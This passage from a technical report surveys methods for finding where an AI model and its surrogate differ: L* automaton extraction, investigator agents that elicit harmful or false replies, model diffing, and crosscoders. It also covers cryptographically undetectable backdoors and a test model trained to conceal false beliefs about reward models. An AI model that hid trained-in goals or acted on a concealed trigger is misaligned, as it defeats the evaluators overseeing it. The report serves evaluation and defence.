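Choosing α without labels is also untested for surrogates, and seems the step most likely to fail. It uses the KL divergence to predict the failure rate, but most of the divergence between a surrogate and its original may be unrelated to the failure. An evaluator could instead label a small batch at several values of α.

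The slope formula holds mathematically for any two models that can produce the same texts. In the models tested so far, the line has also stayed nearly straight all the way back to the rare rate, but it may curve more in others. Before relying on ALE for a surrogate, an evaluator could try it on a behaviour that occurs about once in 10,000 replies and check the estimates against 100,000 ordinary rollouts of each model.

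## Searching for inputs on which the two differ

An evaluator who wants to know whether two models ever disagree can test any inputs, representative or not, because running both models on an input shows whether they disagree on it. However, a search that finds no disagreements puts no upper limit on the disagreement rate, unlike a random sample with none.

### Exact learning

The theory of such searches comes from exact learning, in which an algorithm builds a perfect copy of an unknown system using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm gives the system one input and receives its label. In an equivalence query, the algorithm proposes a complete copy and receives either an input on which the copy and the system differ or confirmation that none exists.

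The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It learns finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time, move among a fixed set of nodes, and accept or reject the string according to the node they end on. Suppose the unknown system accepts every string of a's and b's that never has two a's in a row. L* would proceed as follows:

1. Membership queries show that the system accepts the empty string, "a" and "b". Nothing distinguishes these strings yet, so L* proposes an automaton with one node that accepts everything.
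2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "aa", which the system rejects.
3. Adding an "a" to the empty string gives a string that the system accepts, but adding one to "a" does not. The empty string and "a" must therefore lead to different nodes. From now on, L* checks every string both alone and with an extra "a".
4. L* gives strings with the same pair of results the same node, and extends one string from each node by "a" and by "b" until no new pair appears.

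| String | Alone | With "a" added | Node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Accept | Accept | 1 |
| a | Accept | Reject | 2 |
| b | Accept | Accept | 1 |
| aa | Reject | Reject | 3 |
| ab | Accept | Accept | 1 |
| aaa | Reject | Reject | 3 |
| aab | Reject | Reject | 3 |

L* then proposes an automaton with these three nodes, and a second equivalence query confirms it. The process takes 11 different strings and two equivalence queries. Each counterexample adds at least one node, so L* reaches an exact copy after a limited number of wrong proposals. Without the first counterexample, it would have stopped at a copy that accepts everything.

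### Using a neural network as the unknown system

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a list of internal values after each. Membership queries are easy, since the network can label any string. Equivalence queries are probably intractable, so the researchers approximated them with a second copy of the network, built from its internal values:

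1. Divide the possible internal values into regions, and treat each region as a node. At first there is only one region.
2. Follow this copy and L*'s automaton through the same strings until they conflict.
3. Run the disputed strings through the network. If L*'s automaton got one wrong, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, split a region and start again.

Every counterexample is genuine, because the network has labelled it. But the two copies may agree and both be wrong. In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on simple random languages, the search accepted a two-node automaton that matched its network poorly.

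The researchers compared this search with random sampling on two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM. Both were trained to recognise strings of the letters a to z with balanced brackets, and both labelled all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. L* ran for up to 400 seconds on each network.

| Network | Agreement with automaton: search | Agreement with automaton: random | Nesting depth learned: search | Nesting depth learned: random |
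|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 99.98% | 87.12% | 8 | 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% | 94.19% | 8 | 3 |

Random sampling did worse because nested brackets are rare in random strings. With 28 possible characters, a random four-character string has a 1 in 614,656 chance of being "(())", and the sampler tried at most 1,000 strings of each length. On the GRU, the sampler returned two counterexamples, the second after 32.6 seconds. The search returned ten, none of which took more than 11 seconds. The network accepted one of the ten even though its brackets were unbalanced, which shows that it had not learned the rule despite its perfect training record.

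Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found seven counterexamples, each within about eight seconds. The network itself was wrong on three of them, including "25.net", accepting strings that are not email addresses. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 test strings without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.15%, even on strings of the same kind.

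After about three minutes on the email network, L* proposed a 134-node automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. A search can expose a network's mistakes even when the surrogate it builds is inaccurate.

In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues searched for counterexamples by using the current automaton to guide the choice of test strings, ignoring the network's internal values. They detected faulty generalisation that other extraction methods missed.

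*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses L* to learn an automaton from a network and test whether the network ever accepts a forbidden string. If the automaton accepts no forbidden string, the evaluator only has to check that the automaton accepts everything the network accepts. This is the one-sided agreement described earlier for claims that an original never does something. The check relies on random sampling, so it gives statistical evidence, not proof. When the automaton reveals a fault, a loop in it often yields a family of counterexamples.

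### Searching for a behaviour described in advance

L* becomes very slow when a network's behaviour is complicated, and it can't tolerate noisy answers. For language models, researchers instead search directly for prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models called investigators to write prompts that make a target model behave in a described way. Training had three stages:

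1. Collect prompts and the target's replies, then train the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each desired reply, and train it to prefer those that make the reply more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions would have written, so that the investigator finds new strategies.

When a behaviour is described in words, one model writes a reply that fits the description, and a second model, the investigator, then searches for a prompt that would produce that reply. To get Llama 3.1 8B to support the myth that red makes bulls angry, an investigator wrote a question about the visual cues matadors use to provoke them.

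The table shows how often the best of 25 prompts succeeded. The "aberrant behaviours" came from a manual of mental disorders.

| Investigator | False claims | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| First two stages | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All three stages | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The simplest investigator did almost as well as the full method. The later stages helped more on harmful requests, where the second stage raised the success rate from 42% to 98%. However, the automatic grader sometimes counted failures as successes.

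These experiments searched one model at a time. To compare an original with its surrogate, an evaluator could reward an investigator for

log P_original(y | x) − log P_surrogate(y | x),

where x is the prompt and y a reply that shows the behaviour. The reward is high when the original is much likelier than the surrogate to give that reply. Li and colleagues did not try this, and it would still require the evaluator to describe the behaviour first.

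*Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of search on an original model and a surrogate that takes less compute to run. It describes a search for prompts that a model refuses in one number format but answers harmfully in another. The search succeeded in 84.0% of cases on average for two 16-bit formats and 99.5% for 16-bit and 8-bit integers. These are success rates for a deliberate search, so ordinary users might meet such prompts very rarely.

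### Searching for differences without naming them

Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models without specifying those differences beforehand. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,000 real prompts from WildChat and used another language model to list the differences between each pair of replies. They grouped similar differences and summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives more dangerous advice". They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

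They compared this simple method with one that passes both models' replies through a third model and uses sparse autoencoders to find features that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. The two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, but those from the simple method usually described behaviour, while those from the autoencoder method often described symbols. For example, when a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the simple method's hypothesis mentioned tables and the other's mentioned vertical bars and hyphens.

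Both methods detected that a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice was more likely to promote harmful actions. This hypothesis identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%). Both methods failed to detect that a version of Gemma had been trained to assume its user was female, because the model never stated this assumption in its replies to the WildChat prompts. A triggered behaviour would be just as hard to detect if none of the 1,000 prompts contained its trigger.

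Small changes in probability can reveal a difference that never appears in the replies. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and calculated how much fine-tuning had changed each token's logit. They recorded the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then identified the tokens recorded most often. The method uses the same logit difference as logit-difference amplification but doesn't require generating text.

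One of the test models had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what raises the scores that rating systems give AI replies, and then trained to conceal them. Words related to at least a third of these beliefs appeared among the top tokens. "Chocolate", for example, pointed to a belief that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. Using Spanish and other multilingual text revealed a belief about colour words that web text had not. In a separate test, an AI agent was more accurate at identifying what a model had been fine-tuned on when given these tokens than when given tokens from an earlier method based on internal values. The tokens are only clues, so the evaluator still has to find a prompt on which the models' replies differ.

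Kocher and colleagues also examined distilled students, but compared each student with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher. This comparison shows what the student learned, but not what it failed to learn. Comparing the student with its teacher could reveal those failures, but as with amplification, the many other differences between the two models might hide the ones that matter for safety.

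| Study | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | A network and the automaton extracted from it |
| Wang and colleagues | One model in two number formats |
| Kempf and colleagues | A model before and after fine-tuning, and two releases of one model |
| Kocher and colleagues | A model before and after fine-tuning or distillation |
| Li and colleagues | None (one target model at a time) |

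Only the first study searched for differences between an original model and a surrogate of a different design. None of the others compared a small language model with the larger one it was distilled from.

### False discoveries

If each model always gives the same answer to the same input, a single counterexample shows that the two differ, without any statistics. A claim about a pattern needs statistics, because a few striking replies may be due to chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. One method used an investigator agent that chose its queries as it went and kept a research log. Depending on the method, an estimated 40% to 100% of the reported patterns were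 false.

Their first remedy spends half of the queries on proposing patterns and the other half on testing them with new data. Each pattern gets an evidence score E, which is larger when chance is a less likely explanation. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below α, the evaluator finds the largest k for which at least k patterns have

E ≥ K/(α·k),

where K is the maximum number of patterns allowed, and keeps the k with the highest scores. With K = 20 and α = 0.1, a single pattern needs a score of 200, but if five patterns all reach 40, the evaluator can keep all five. One way to calculate the score is E = 0.5/√p, where p is the p-value from an ordinary statistical test. A score of 40 then requires a p-value of about 0.00016.

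This greatly reduced false discoveries, but the methods also found 36% fewer true patterns on average with the same number of queries. A second remedy bases the threshold on the number of patterns tested, rather than on a maximum fixed in advance, and found more of the true patterns. Each experiment examined one model, but the same correction applies to hypotheses about a pair of models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) similarly uses one set of prompts to propose differences between two versions of a model and another to test them.

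### A backdoor that no efficient search can find

Better search methods can't solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved the following about classifiers:

If one-way functions exist, for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the classifier.

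A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. An algorithm is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whoever plants the backdoor keeps a secret key that lets them slightly change any input to get the answer they want from the classifier. Even someone who sees examples of altered inputs can't use them to make new ones.

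Given the backdoored classifier and the clean one it came from, no efficient algorithm without the key has more than a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. Suppose a contractor plants such a backdoor in a classifier that approves or rejects refunds, and the company trains a surrogate on the classifier's answers. Without the key, the company will almost certainly never include a triggering input in its training or test data, so the surrogate won't learn the backdoor and a search for disagreements won't find it.

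The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, not that they are common. It assumes that someone tampers with the classifier, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce a cryptographic backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from the misleading inputs that many classifiers naturally have, which anyone might find and exploit. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a search must fail on a model nobody has tampered with, although it may fail for other reasons. A deceptive model that waited for a signal evaluators couldn't forge would present a similar difficulty, but the theorem doesn't address whether training could produce one.

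Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues also studied how to disable a backdoor without finding it. One approach averages the classifier's answers over many copies of each input, each with small random changes. This works only if the random changes are larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and larger changes make the classifier less accurate.

### What access to the internals adds

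A model's internal values can guide a search towards inputs that random sampling would miss, as they did for Weiss and colleagues. They may also reveal traits that the model doesn't express. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals might have exposed its assumption about the user.

A crosscoder compares two models' internals by learning one set of features that can reconstruct the internal values of both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model to make differences easier to find. They compared pairs of language models with different designs. A surrogate and its original usually differ in design too, though the models they paired were unrelated. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for. Strengthening it made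 the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright.

Most of the features that seemed exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. On artificial data with known answers, reserving features helped the crosscoder find more of the real differences but usually produced more false ones. One broad feature, which made a Chinese model's answers follow Communist Party positions, appeared in every training run, but several narrower ones appeared only in some. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which the evaluator should then test by changing each feature and observing the model's behaviour.

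*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that finding a feature only in a fine-tuned model doesn't prove that the model uses it, and that failing to find it in the original doesn't prove that the original can't behave the same way. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that its crosscoder variant, which compares a model with its fine-tuned version, identified the purpose of fine-tuning about as well as an agent that could question the model repeatedly.

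Access to a model's internals isn't always enough to find a planted backdoor or the inputs that activate it. With the first kind that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the backdoor but could not find an input that activates it. They also proved a stronger result for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose first set of parameters is random and never trained. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell whether such a network has a backdoor, even with all of its parameters and training data. The attacker can follow the prescribed training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden this way could survive if all the network's parameters were then trained, as they are in modern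 language models.
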